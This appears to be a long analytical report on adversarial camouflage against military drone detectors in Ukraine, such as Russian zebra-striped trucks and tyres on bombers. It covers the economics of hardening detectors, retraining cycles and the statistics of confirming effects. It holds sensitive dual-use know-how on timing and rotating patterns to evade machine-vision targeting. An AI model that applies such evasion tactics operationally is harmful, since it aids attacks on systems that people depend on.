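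The fieldwork is probably the expensive part, since someone still has to paint trucks, film them from drones in different weather and discard the patterns that fail. If programming made up 30% of the invented $500,000, and AI tools did all of it for free, the cost per truck would fall from $5,200 to $3,700 for the smaller army, but only from $250 to $235 for the larger one. Cheaper programming mostly helps small attackers, though it lets any attacker try more designs before testing the best ones outdoors.

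An army can also improvise camouflage instead of designing it, as Russian crews seem to have done with dazzle paint on trucks and tyres on bombers. This costs very little, so even a small effect makes it worthwhile.

### When should the defender pay for a robust model?

The side that owns the drones has to decide whether to protect them by hardening their detector, for example through adversarial training. A hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Raff and colleagues worked out when hardening is worth the extra mistakes, and although they wrote for companies, their calculation also applies to armies.

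Let A be the normal model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost to hardening, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. (In earlier examples, p was the chance that a pattern works.) An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, whereas the hardened model makes errors on attacked inputs only at its ordinary rate. The average costs per input are then

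without hardening: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

with hardening: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Subtracting one from the other shows that hardening pays when

cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is the damage that hardening prevents on attacked inputs. The right side is the damage from the extra mistakes it causes on ordinary ones. Solving for p gives

p > cₙz / (cₐ(A − z) + cₙz)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the pz terms cancel and break-even is at z = pA. For a model with 90% accuracy that loses five percentage points to hardening, p is then 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, p falls to 0.05/(10 × 0.85 + 0.05), or about 0.6%.

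The general equation printed in the paper appears to be missing a factor of z. With equal costs, it would reduce to pA = 1, which is possible only if every input is an attack and the model is otherwise perfect. The result Raff and colleagues use, z = pA, is correct. In their example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, so a hardened version is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which means losing less than one percentage point.

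For a drone that hunts trucks, p is roughly the share of trucks that carry an adversarial pattern. Missing a truck because of its pattern usually harms the drone's owner about as much as missing one because of fog, so 5.6% is the natural threshold. If the enemy puts patterns only on its most valuable vehicles, such as air defence launchers, the lower threshold is more realistic.

Both thresholds assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, which is far from true outdoors. If an attack succeeds with probability s and otherwise has no effect, the break-even point with equal costs becomes

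z = psA

With s at 50%, hardening is worthwhile once more than 11% of trucks carry a pattern. With s at 9%, that share must exceed 62%, and at 5%, hardening would not be worthwhile even if every enemy truck carried one. The calculation favors hardening because it assumes that the hardened model resists every attack. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training gave no protection against patches, and an army that got the same result would lose accuracy without gaining any protection.

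The extra training also costs money. Raff and colleagues estimate that making a model robust can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That could deter a small company, but an army can divide the cost among many drones. If ordinary training costs $1,000, 100 to 1,000 times as much is $100,000 to $1 million, or $1 to $10 per drone for 100,000 drones. The lost accuracy matters more. If each drone meets one ordinary truck, a loss of five percentage points means 5,000 more mistakes.

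Before accepting that loss, the army would want to know p. Raff and colleagues recommend regularly checking a random sample of a model's answers by hand, which gives a likely upper limit on p. If inspectors examine 53 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that p is below 5.6%. To be as confident that p is below the 0.6% threshold, they would need to examine about 510 and find none. With drones, it is hard to find the right inputs to inspect, because the detector draws no box around a truck it misses. The sample would have to come from trucks found in other ways, such as by a pilot, a radar or a soldier on the ground.

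## How long does a pattern work before the enemy retrains?

An army that doesn't harden its detector in advance can retrain it after meeting a pattern. The pattern keeps working until the army loads the new model onto its drones. Before that, somebody has to notice that the software is missing trucks, and engineers have to collect and label pictures of the pattern, then train and test the model.

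Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2022 how long each step takes. They drew on the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. They concluded that it was important to be quick in recognising that a device no longer worked, withdrawing it and sending out a replacement. Their times are judgements rather than measurements, and there is little published evidence from Ukraine to check them against.

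| Step | RAND's estimate (2022) | Reported practice in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failures | Highly variable | No published figure |
| Developing a fix | Days to weeks | About a week to collect data on a new threat (sound sensors only) |
| Sending out new software | Hours | Remote updates (sound sensors only) |
| Training personnel | Weeks | 30 minutes to a day to learn a drone's autonomous features |

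The last row compares different things. RAND's figure, in weeks, covers new tactics as well as new software, while the Ukrainian figure, from CSIS, is for teaching an operator to use the equipment. Pilots may need no new training for a better detector if their screen looks the same.

### Noticing the failures

Besides luck, how soon the enemy notices a pattern depends on how often people spot-check the software and on statistical alerts, according to Zhang and colleagues. An analyst can learn little from one missed truck, because Ukraine's software already misses about 30% of enemy hardware. But at that rate, the chance of missing three painted trucks in a row is only 0.3³, or 2.7%, assuming the misses are independent. An analyst who counts misses by type of paint could become suspicious quickly.

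First, though, a person has to find the painted trucks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that analysts open a random 2% of the clips in which the software found nothing, and spot the truck in 80% of those that show one. If n such clips come in each day, the average wait for the first find is

1 / (0.02 × 0.8 × n) days

At five clips a day, finding one truck takes 12.5 days and finding three takes more than five weeks. At 100 clips a day, finding three takes about two days. If an army paints its whole fleet, its pattern will therefore stop working sooner.

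Vezha, the module that analyses Ukrainian drone video, could make it easier or harder to notice that a pattern is fooling the software. CSIS reported in 2025 that people still did most of the classifying and logging of what the video showed. Whenever an operator logs a truck that the software did not mark, the system has a record of the failure, and a simple program could count those records. But the software also ranks video streams by activity and gives low priority to those over relatively empty fields. If paint hides the only truck on a road, the stream looks empty to the software and fewer people watch it. The detection system processes more than 100,000 streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, so people can't give all of them equal attention.

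People can spot garish paint whether or not it fools the software. Outsiders learned of Russia's striped trucks from photographs on social media. Splinter camouflage in ordinary army colours would attract less notice, so it might work for longer.

### Collecting pictures and training a new model

One expert quoted by RFE/RL said that retraining on dazzle paint takes thousands of pictures. At one minute per picture, labelling 3,000 takes 50 hours, or about a working day for six people. Gathering them may take longer, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If a team receives 20 clips a day and gets ten usefully different frames from each, it needs 15 days to collect 3,000.

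A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that labelling and cleaning data, along with training the model, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. But he was describing building good models in general, and adding one pattern to a working model is a smaller task.

Synthetic pictures can greatly shorten the collection step. Engineers who already have thousands of labelled pictures of plain trucks can outline each truck, lay the new pattern over it and adjust for the angle and light. The boxes and labels stay correct, so nobody has to redo them. In principle, a few clear photographs of one painted truck would be enough to start. But a pattern pasted onto a picture may not look the way real paint does through a cheap camera. The attacker had to deal with the same gap when turning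 a digital pattern into paint. The engineers therefore still need some real pictures, at least for testing.

Testing must show that the new model finds painted trucks, still finds plain ones, and has not started marking striped awnings or civilian lorries. A rushed update that skipped these tests could do more damage than the paint. The Avengers team, which develops AI for the Ukrainian defence ministry, keeps a set of test pictures that does not overlap with its training data. CSIS reports that, for a given tank, this set includes pictures with other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets.

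### How quickly does Ukraine retrain?

The clearest public figure concerns Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound and uses software to tell them apart. CSIS reports that when a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, then updates all the stations remotely.

A week is within RAND's range of days to weeks, but Zvook is probably a favourable case for fast retraining. Its stations stay in one place and have a data connection, whereas many attack drones sit in boxes until someone flies them. Drone makers also don't normally change a new drone's engine noise as soon as the system can recognise it.

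CSIS says that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their image recognition models on new combat data to keep up with decoys and camouflage. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage, but declined to give specifics. Neither says how many days it takes to produce a new model after a new pattern appears.

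Ukrainian practice suggests that the interval can be short. Developers prefer to train small models on small datasets, because such models run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that most of the algorithms guiding Ukrainian drones in their final approach come from free open-source models, which engineers retrain on classified battle data, often for one sector of the front or one type of drone. A team that only has to fix the model for its own sector needs fewer pictures, but someone has to repeat the work for every other sector where the paint appears.

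Ukraine has also made it easier for companies to get data. The ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from the Delta system, and keeps adding more. Companies can train their own models there under licence. A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, was built with the American software company Palantir and opened in January 2026. By June, more than 100 companies were using it (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). At first it would have been little help against painted trucks, because it began with pictures of aerial targets such as Shahed drones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*).

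Foreign companies may take longer to retrain against a new pattern because they get Ukraine's data after a delay. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain is the first outside government to gain access to Avengers Labs, and that up to a dozen British companies will be able to use it. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect its soldiers, and the companies can't download it.

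Far more raw video is available than labelled data. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users had gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage. The 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs would make only about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Those frames are far more varied than 46 hours of one flight would be, but the gap shows how little drone footage gets labelled.

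If a hundred companies train their detectors on the same data, the same paint pattern may fool them all.

Russia can retrain too. Its defence ministry has set up a service that gives drone developers combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Analysts quoted by Euromaidan Press think Russia is behind Ukraine in organising such data. If they are right, Ukrainian patterns would work for longer than Russian ones.

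Recent update times for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for detecting objects in drone and satellite imagery, are hard to find in public sources. The experience of Skydio, an American drone maker, suggests that the time needed depends heavily on the kind of fix. Its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian forces easily jammed. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing the X10D, a new drone that could resist jamming. By contrast, CSIS reports that the company refines its target-recognition models continuously. A painted pattern is a weak countermeasure in this respect because the enemy can usually answer it with software alone.

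### A third of the time

Suppose retraining takes L days from the first use of a pattern, and the other side switches to a new pattern every T days. Each pattern works for L days and then fails until the next one appears, so

share of time protected = L / T

If L is 10 days and T is 30, the trucks are protected a third of the time. If T is shorter than L, the enemy never catches up and the trucks are protected all the time.

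The same reasoning gives the best moment to repaint. Let v be the value of the damage a working pattern prevents per truck per day, and m the cost of each change. When T is at least L, the average gain per day is

(vL − m) / T

If vL is larger than m, this grows as T shrinks to L. Repainting sooner than that wastes a pattern that still works. So an army should either repaint just as the old pattern fails or not repaint at all. In practice, it can't see when the enemy deploys a new model and can only guess from its own losses.

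Retraining also changes the earlier comparison with nets. The larger army in that example paid $250 per truck for a pattern that lasted 50 trips. With a 50% chance that the pattern worked, each prevented hit cost about $1,700. If a truck makes two trips a day and the pattern lasts only ten days, the $250 covers just 20 trips, and the cost per prevented hit rises to about $4,200, almost the same as for the net over a busy road.

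### Late updates and slow painting

The model assumes that every drone gets the new software on the same day. Ukraine has more than 200 companies making drones with AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, and its defence marketplace offers 46 AI products. They won't all update together. If 40% of the drones get new software after ten days and the rest don't get it within the 30 days, the protected share is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1, or 73%, instead of 33%.

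Attack drones don't stay in service long, which limits this effect. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024, and most of them fly once. If a drone typically reaches the front a few weeks after it leaves the factory, old software disappears within weeks as units use up their stock, even if nobody updates drones in the field.

Painting is slow as well. Russia's dazzle patterns cover nearly the whole truck, including the wheels and tyres, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage to Counter AI Drones*. Suppose an army has 10,000 trucks and can paint 400 a day. The job takes 25 days, but the enemy has a new model ready ten days after the first painted truck appears on the road. By then, only 4,000 trucks have the pattern, and it will no longer work for the other 6,000. Over the 30 days, the pattern protects only about 7% of the fleet's truck-days.

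If 60% of the drones also miss the update, the figure rises to about 38%. With these invented numbers, the two corrections nearly cancel out, and the result is close to the simple model's one third. Other numbers would give very different results, but in this example the defender probably gains most from getting updates onto every drone. The attacker could print patterns on covers that a crew can swap in minutes, or keep painted trucks out of sight until enough of them are ready.

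### Does learning one pattern protect against the next?

The cycle restarts with each new pattern only if the detector hasn't already learned to handle it. If retraining also protects against a share g of future patterns, the protected share of time falls to

(1 − g) × L / T

With g at 50%, the original one third becomes one sixth. Whether g is large is the most important unknown in the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe an easy update against "that specific example". Their own radar detector recovered after retraining on reflectors, but they retested it only on the same kind of reflector. Much of a public backbone's weakness can survive fine-tuning, so an attacker who knows the backbone has a good starting point for the next design.

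A model trained to resist one kind of attack can fail completely against another, as Zhou and colleagues found with patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) similarly found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that standard adversarial training helped little against patterned spectacle frames and stickers on stop signs. They then trained models on images with a rectangular adversarial pattern placed where it did the most harm. These models resisted the spectacle frames and stickers much better, despite being trained on neither.

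The training patterns didn't have to match the later attack, as long as they also covered part of the picture with strong changes, which is encouraging for the defender. An army could train its detector on trucks painted in thousands of random stripes, swirls and blotches, so that it relies more on shape than on colour. That would probably help against a crew that swaps zebra stripes for swirls. But the experiments used classifiers rather than detectors, and an attacker who knows about the training can calculate a new pattern against a model trained the same way.

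Broad training also increases false alarms. A military detector should not treat every vehicle of roughly the right shape as a target, and a Belgian specialist quoted by RFE/RL warns that a model trained to recognize military buses could also label school buses as military.

### Saving a pattern for one operation

If the enemy needs at least several days to respond, a pattern first used on the first morning of a two-day operation can work throughout. That is a strong reason not to use the pattern earlier.

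Suppose a pattern lasts ten days after its first use. In a quiet period with 50 truck trips a day, it covers 500 trips. In an offensive with 400 a day, it covers 4,000. But while the army saves the pattern for an offensive, the enemy updates its software for other reasons and may spoil the pattern without ever seeing it. If the chance of that is 20% a month, a pattern saved for six months has a 26% chance of still working and would cover about 1,050 trips on average. After ten months, the average falls to about 430 trips, fewer than the 500 the army would have covered by using the pattern at once.

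Britain faced a similar choice with chaff, strips of metal foil that fill a radar screen with false echoes. It had chaff ready in 1942 but held it back until July 1943, largely because it feared Germany would copy it. Germany had also developed chaff and was holding it back for the same reason. On the first night of use, over Hamburg, Britain lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual. German night fighters partly recovered within weeks by relying less on radar. During the delay, Britain had lost many bombers that chaff might have saved.

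British planners could be fairly sure that chaff would work, because foil reflects radio waves whatever the operator has learned. An army that holds a paint pattern in reserve cannot be as sure that it will work against the enemy's latest model. Neither side would learn much from a trial on a few trucks. With five undetected clips a day, the enemy would take more than five weeks to find three of them, but the army would need many trips to tell a working pattern from good luck. If drones normally hit trucks on 1% of trips, trucks without the pattern would have a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a hit.

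## What has been seen in combat, and why is it hard to confirm?

Two cases from the war in Ukraine come closest to showing how machine vision performs in combat against deliberately altered targets. Russian forces laid tyres on bombers in 2023 and painted bold stripes on trucks in 2026. No one seems to have published a measurement of either tactic's effect.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show tyres on the wings and body of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Tyres soon appeared on Tu-160 bombers there too, and later on other types of aircraft.

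Some observers thought the tyres were a physical shield against small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* offers a different explanation, that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare what their cameras see with a stored library of targets. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine had reportedly begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile with an infrared seeker. It had also received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets at the end of the flight.

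Tyres suit that purpose better than paint would. They break up a wing's outline in an ordinary image and probably change its thermal image too, because thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than thin metal.

The best-known statement about the tyres came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. At a think-tank event in September 2024, she said that when a plane seen from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as official confirmation of what Russia was trying to do.

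The CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, supports a weaker claim. In the passage about tyres, Moore didn't mention Russia, a particular weapon or a measured effect. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and used them to argue that soldiers should be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves. She said that if an update takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She may have known more than she could say in public, but her words establish only that tyres confuse many models.

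Russia kept using the tyres for more than a year. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, in October 2024. This suggests somebody in the Russian air force thought they helped. But old tyres cost almost nothing, so even a slight hope of protection would justify keeping them.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several bomber bases. *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2025) lists Olenya among them. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft in all. To conclude from this that the tyres had failed, one would need to know which aircraft had tyres that day and whether software or a person guided each drone in its last seconds.

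### Stripes on trucks

In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began posting pictures of a Kamaz army truck covered in black and white zebra stripes. A Ural truck with a swirling, leaf-like pattern appeared at about the same time.

The trucks were under heavy attack by then. Ukrainian strikes in the occupied south had doubled between February and March, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wrapped the occupied south in three layers of drones* (2026). Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that the open-source project Oko Gora counted more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

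Russian reports linked the paint to one drone, the American-made Hornet. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) says the stripes help conceal the truck's real contours from the drone's optics. It doesn't explain how the pattern was chosen.

The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and doesn't publish the drone's specifications. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives the fullest public description, based on open sources and Russian studies of wreckage. The drone usually flies along a road at a height of up to 200 metres. It has two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Its software marks possible targets on the operator's screen and names their type, and the operator decides which one to attack. The drone can lock on from 300 to 500 metres away on average and then dive by itself at up to 200 kilometres an hour,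 a speed at which it covers 500 metres in nine seconds.

Before the lock, stripes that fool the software would keep it from prompting the operator, although he may still notice the truck himself. RFE/RL reports that this way of attacking could let one person oversee several drones. An operator watching four screens depends on prompts much more than one watching a single video, so the stripes could matter more as operators take on more drones.

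### What did the experts expect?

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL why the stripes might work. A detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian trucks, the obvious cues would be forest-green paint and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion. If the drone's database contains no dazzle patterns, he said, they would certainly affect the detector's performance.

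Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks "out of distribution", or unlike the images a detector was trained on, and that it may be more effective than many people realise. He also expected any one design to work only for a short time. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) recounts that he made the same point to The Economist in July, saying that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to be in the training data. Both experts were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither cited a test on the Hornet.

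Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at RUSI, a British defence think tank, was more guarded. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, he said the answer would depend on several things, including the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

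Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, added in the same report that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat. This is a good objection to painting trucks in general, but it is weaker for the Hornet, because the thermal camera mentioned in Russian reports was still experimental in early spring 2026. At least at first, the paint may have been used against a drone that had only a visible-light camera.

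Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises a different objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Dazzle paint on First World War ships made it hard for submarine crews to judge speed, heading and distance, but machine vision doesn't rely on those judgements to recognise targets. This rules out the original reason for the paint, but a detector could still fail on a striped truck because its training images included none.

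Some of the strongest doubts came from Russian bloggers, who had reason to hope the paint worked. Charter 97 quotes one channel as saying that the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms and that only practice would tell. Another blogger, Kirill Fedorov, thought they were useless against drones flown by a person. The channel Two Majors joked that they would help only if the truck drove in a herd of zebras.

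Two Majors also reported an experiment with three AI services, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. All three identified the truck and its camouflage. This is the closest thing to a published test, but it used the wrong models. These services run very large general-purpose models in data centres, while the Hornet has to run its software on board. The pictures in circulation also showed the trucks close up. From 300 metres, with the 60-degree lens assumed earlier, an 8-metre truck would be only about 44 pixels long.

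Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. He refused to give specifics about how Ukraine was adapting to the camouflage, and his refusal is consistent with the camouflage having worked for two weeks or never having worked.

TWZ points out that the paint could backfire, because Ukraine could train a drone to look for the stripes, which look like nothing else on the battlefield. But Marijan warned that training a drone too heavily on one pattern could make it flag a logo on a civilian lorry.

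### Did anyone calculate the patterns?

The stripes and the tyres would count as adversarial attacks in the laboratory sense only if someone had calculated the stripe pattern or tyre placement, and no public evidence shows that anyone did. The bloggers who published the pictures described an attempt to confuse drones, and none of the reports mentions a surrogate model, a program or a design file.

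The trucks' paint also suggests improvisation. TWZ couldn't tell whether the crews had put white paint over black or straight onto the standard dark green. The zebra and leaf designs share little beyond high contrast, as one would expect if different workshops had each tried their own idea.

The stripes' appearance can't show how they were designed, though, and the same was true of the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. A program limited to white paint on a green truck might well produce bold stripes too.

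Better photographs would allow two further checks. An analyst could look for the same pattern in nearly the same position on many trucks, which would suggest that crews had worked from a common design. This would be only a hint, because they could have copied a hand-drawn one. The analyst could also generate 999 random stripe patterns with the same colours and coverage, put each one and the real pattern on a 3D model of a Kamaz, and compare how well they fool a detector. If the real stripes were no better than random ones, they would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the detector best. But an analyst who tried 70 detectors would have about a 7% chance of seeing such a result at least once by luck, if the detectors' results were independent. A poor score would also prove little, because the designer might have used a detector that the analyst didn't test.

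An improvised pattern can still make a detector perform worse. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, just covering part of a car's roof with a random patch caused most of the harm. If stripes on Kamaz trucks worked, that would show that a detector in combat can fail on unfamiliar vehicles, but not that using gradients to calculate a pattern would add anything. Even if the stripes failed, a calculated pattern might still do better.

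### How much does one miss prove?

If a video shows a Hornet diving at a striped truck and missing, the paint is only one of many possible causes. Shumlianskyi attributes some misses to an automatic dive that didn't allow for small obstacles or couldn't turn sharply enough. The driver may have swerved, or someone may have shot the drone down. In June, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026) described armed convoy escorts that appeared at about the same time as the paint.

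A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from one attack is. Assume that drones miss plain trucks 40% of the time, and that working paint would raise this to 55%. An observer who starts out thinking that the paint is as likely to work as not should, after one miss, put the chance that it works at

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40) = 58%

After one hit, the figure is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.60), or 43%. A picture of a burnt-out striped truck should therefore change opinions about as little as a picture of one that escaped.

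The operator's decisions can also make the truck's fate a misleading sign of whether the paint worked. If the stripes fool the software but the operator sees the truck and selects it anyway, the truck is destroyed even though the paint worked. If the software marks the truck correctly but the operator fears that it is civilian and flies on, the truck survives even though the paint did nothing.

### How many attacks would be enough?

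With enough attacks, much of the luck averages out. Let p₁ be the hit rate for plain trucks, p₂ the rate for painted ones and p̄ the average of the two. The number of attacks needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of concluding that the paint makes a difference when it doesn't. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

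| Hit rate, plain trucks | Hit rate, painted trucks | Attacks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 42 |
| 60% | 45% | 173 |
| 60% | 55% | about 1,530 |

If painting trucks lowered the success rate of attacks on them from 60% to 45%, it would save 15 trucks in every 100 attacks, which would easily justify the paint. But an analyst would need data from 173 attacks on painted trucks and 173 on plain ones to detect that drop reliably.

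Those attacks also have to be comparable, with the same type of drone, the same software and similar weather, roads and escorts. The paint will look less effective than it is if crews use it on the trucks that take the most dangerous roads, and more effective if they use it on the trucks with the best escorts.

Attacks on the same day tend to succeed or fail together because they face the same weather and use the same software. If attacks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of attacks needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten attacks a day and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so the number needed rises from 173 to 329.

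Collecting the data would take a long time. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss*, the analyst Clément Molin counted 600 Russian trucks destroyed or damaged in June 2026, or 20 a day. If 60% of attacks succeed, there are about 33 attacks a day. If one attacked truck in 20 has stripes, 173 attacks on striped trucks would take more than three months, and by then Ukraine may have retrained its detector.

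Counting attacks may also be the wrong approach, because a pattern that hides a truck completely prevents the attack, which then never enters the count. A conspicuous pattern could instead attract attacks. Charter 97 reports that dazzle-painted ships in the First World War drew more attacks because they were easier to see. Counting every trip would be better, but it requires a much larger sample because drones hit trucks on only a small share of trips. Telling a 1% chance of a hit per trip from a 0.5% chance takes about 4,700 trips in each group.

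### Who has the data?

Russia knows which trucks it painted, how often they drove and which ones came back, but it normally can't see whether a drone's software recognised them. It has recovered a lot of Hornet wreckage. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* describes the best-reported case, in which the drone was missing the software that makes it work. Engineers who took it apart could study its cameras and radio but not run its detector on pictures of striped trucks.

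Ukraine has the software and any video and logs its drones send back before they explode, but it doesn't know how many painted trucks drove past unnoticed. Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. If the paint works, Russia doesn't want to prompt Ukraine to retrain the software, and Ukraine doesn't want to encourage Russia to paint more trucks. If it fails, Ukraine may be happy to let Russia waste the effort.

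The public mostly sees successful strikes. Suppose drones attack 100 plain trucks and hit 60, then attack 100 striped trucks and hit 45. If Ukraine publishes videos of every hit and no misses, viewers see 105 hits and an apparent success rate of 100% for both kinds of truck. Russian channels are selective too, posting the wreckage of drones that failed.

Molin's count has the same limit, because he includes only strikes he can confirm from video. It rose to 240 trucks in the first week of July, or 34 a day. The increase doesn't show that the paint failed, since Ukraine was also flying more drones. Russia was also adding cages and armed escorts and sending more convoys down back roads. If only 5% of the trucks had stripes, even perfect paint would have lowered the June figure from about 20 hits a day to 19, too small a change to notice in a total rising so fast.

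A list of hits could still be useful with one more number, the share of trucks on the road that have stripes. If that share is f, and striped trucks make up a share g of the hits, the risk to a striped truck compared with a plain one is

(g / f) / ((1 − g) / (1 − f))

Suppose 10% of the trucks on the road have stripes, but only 5% of the trucks that are hit do. A striped truck's risk of being hit is then 0.47 times that of an unstriped truck. Among 600 hits, 30 trucks would be striped, instead of the 60 expected if paint made no difference. That gap is much too large to be chance if the hits are independent. Reconnaissance video could show what share of trucks on the road have stripes, at least to people with access to it. The ratio of the two risks would still reflect differences in routes and escorts as well as the effect of the paint, and it would be wrong if analysts also overlooked striped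 trucks in the video.

### What does the lack of confirmed cases show?

No public source confirms that any army has used a calculated pattern against an enemy's image-recognition system in combat. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and also found very little evidence of such attacks in civilian life. How much this lack of reports matters depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack.

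Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that some army has used an adversarial pattern in combat. If the public would have had an 80% chance of hearing about it by now, the lack of reports should lower that belief to about 8%. If the chance was only 10%, the belief should fall to about 28%. For a secret pattern on a few vehicles, 10% seems closer to the truth. A pattern on thousands of trucks would be hard to keep secret, as the zebra stripes show, although outsiders might mistake it for ordinary camouflage.

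Dozens of Russian trucks were still burning each day in July, so the paint had not made Russia's supply routes safe. These losses rule out a large effect across the whole fleet, but a moderate effect on a few hundred trucks, or one that lasted for two weeks in June, would not have been visible in the published figures.

### What would settle the question?

Ukraine's logs would be the best evidence of whether the stripes worked. For each pass over a truck, they would have to record the software version, the distance, the detector's score in every frame, what the operator selected and what happened next. If striped trucks scored 0.3 and plain ones scored 0.8 under similar conditions, the paint was fooling the detector, whether or not the drones hit.

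Recorded video allows an even better comparison, because engineers could edit out the stripes and run both versions through the same detector, keeping the road, light and angle the same. They would have to check that the editing itself didn't change the detector's score, for example by digitally adding stripes to footage of plain trucks, removing them, and comparing the result with the original. Running the original striped footage through older and newer versions of the software would show when an update ended the effect.

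Ukraine could test how the stripes affect the detector outside combat, and may have done so already. It could paint them on a captured Kamaz, fly a Hornet without a warhead over the truck and record how often the software marks it. If the stripes cut the marking rate from 60% to 30%, 42 independent passes over the painted truck and 42 over a plain one would usually be enough to detect the difference.

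Russia could run its own trial by painting a randomly chosen half of its trucks and comparing losses. Random selection would spread dangerous roads and good escorts roughly evenly between the two groups. With 300 trips a day, half of them by painted trucks, each group would reach 4,700 trips in about a month, assuming Ukraine didn't update its software in the meantime.

None of these tests would reveal where the pattern came from. To learn that, investigators would need the surrogate models, the pictures used in the calculation, and a finished pattern that matched the paint on real trucks. These design files would prove that somebody had calculated the pattern, even if it never fooled a drone. To confirm that an adversarial attack succeeded in combat, someone would need both the attacker's files and the defender's logs, and the two sides are unlikely to share either while the war lasts.

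## What have defence analysts concluded since 2017?

Defence analysts have had little evidence from combat, so they have had to judge adversarial attacks from laboratory results, a few outdoor trials and older kinds of deception. Some have called the danger serious and already present, while others think researchers exaggerate it. Most of the warnings came from people who ran no tests themselves, and the best-known sceptical conclusion came from a team that tested only attempts to hide things.

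### The early warnings

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed AI for the Pentagon in January 2017. It admired what deep learning could do but considered the technology immature, partly because engineers couldn't verify how a large network would behave. JASON relied on published research and didn't try to estimate what an enemy could achieve in the field.

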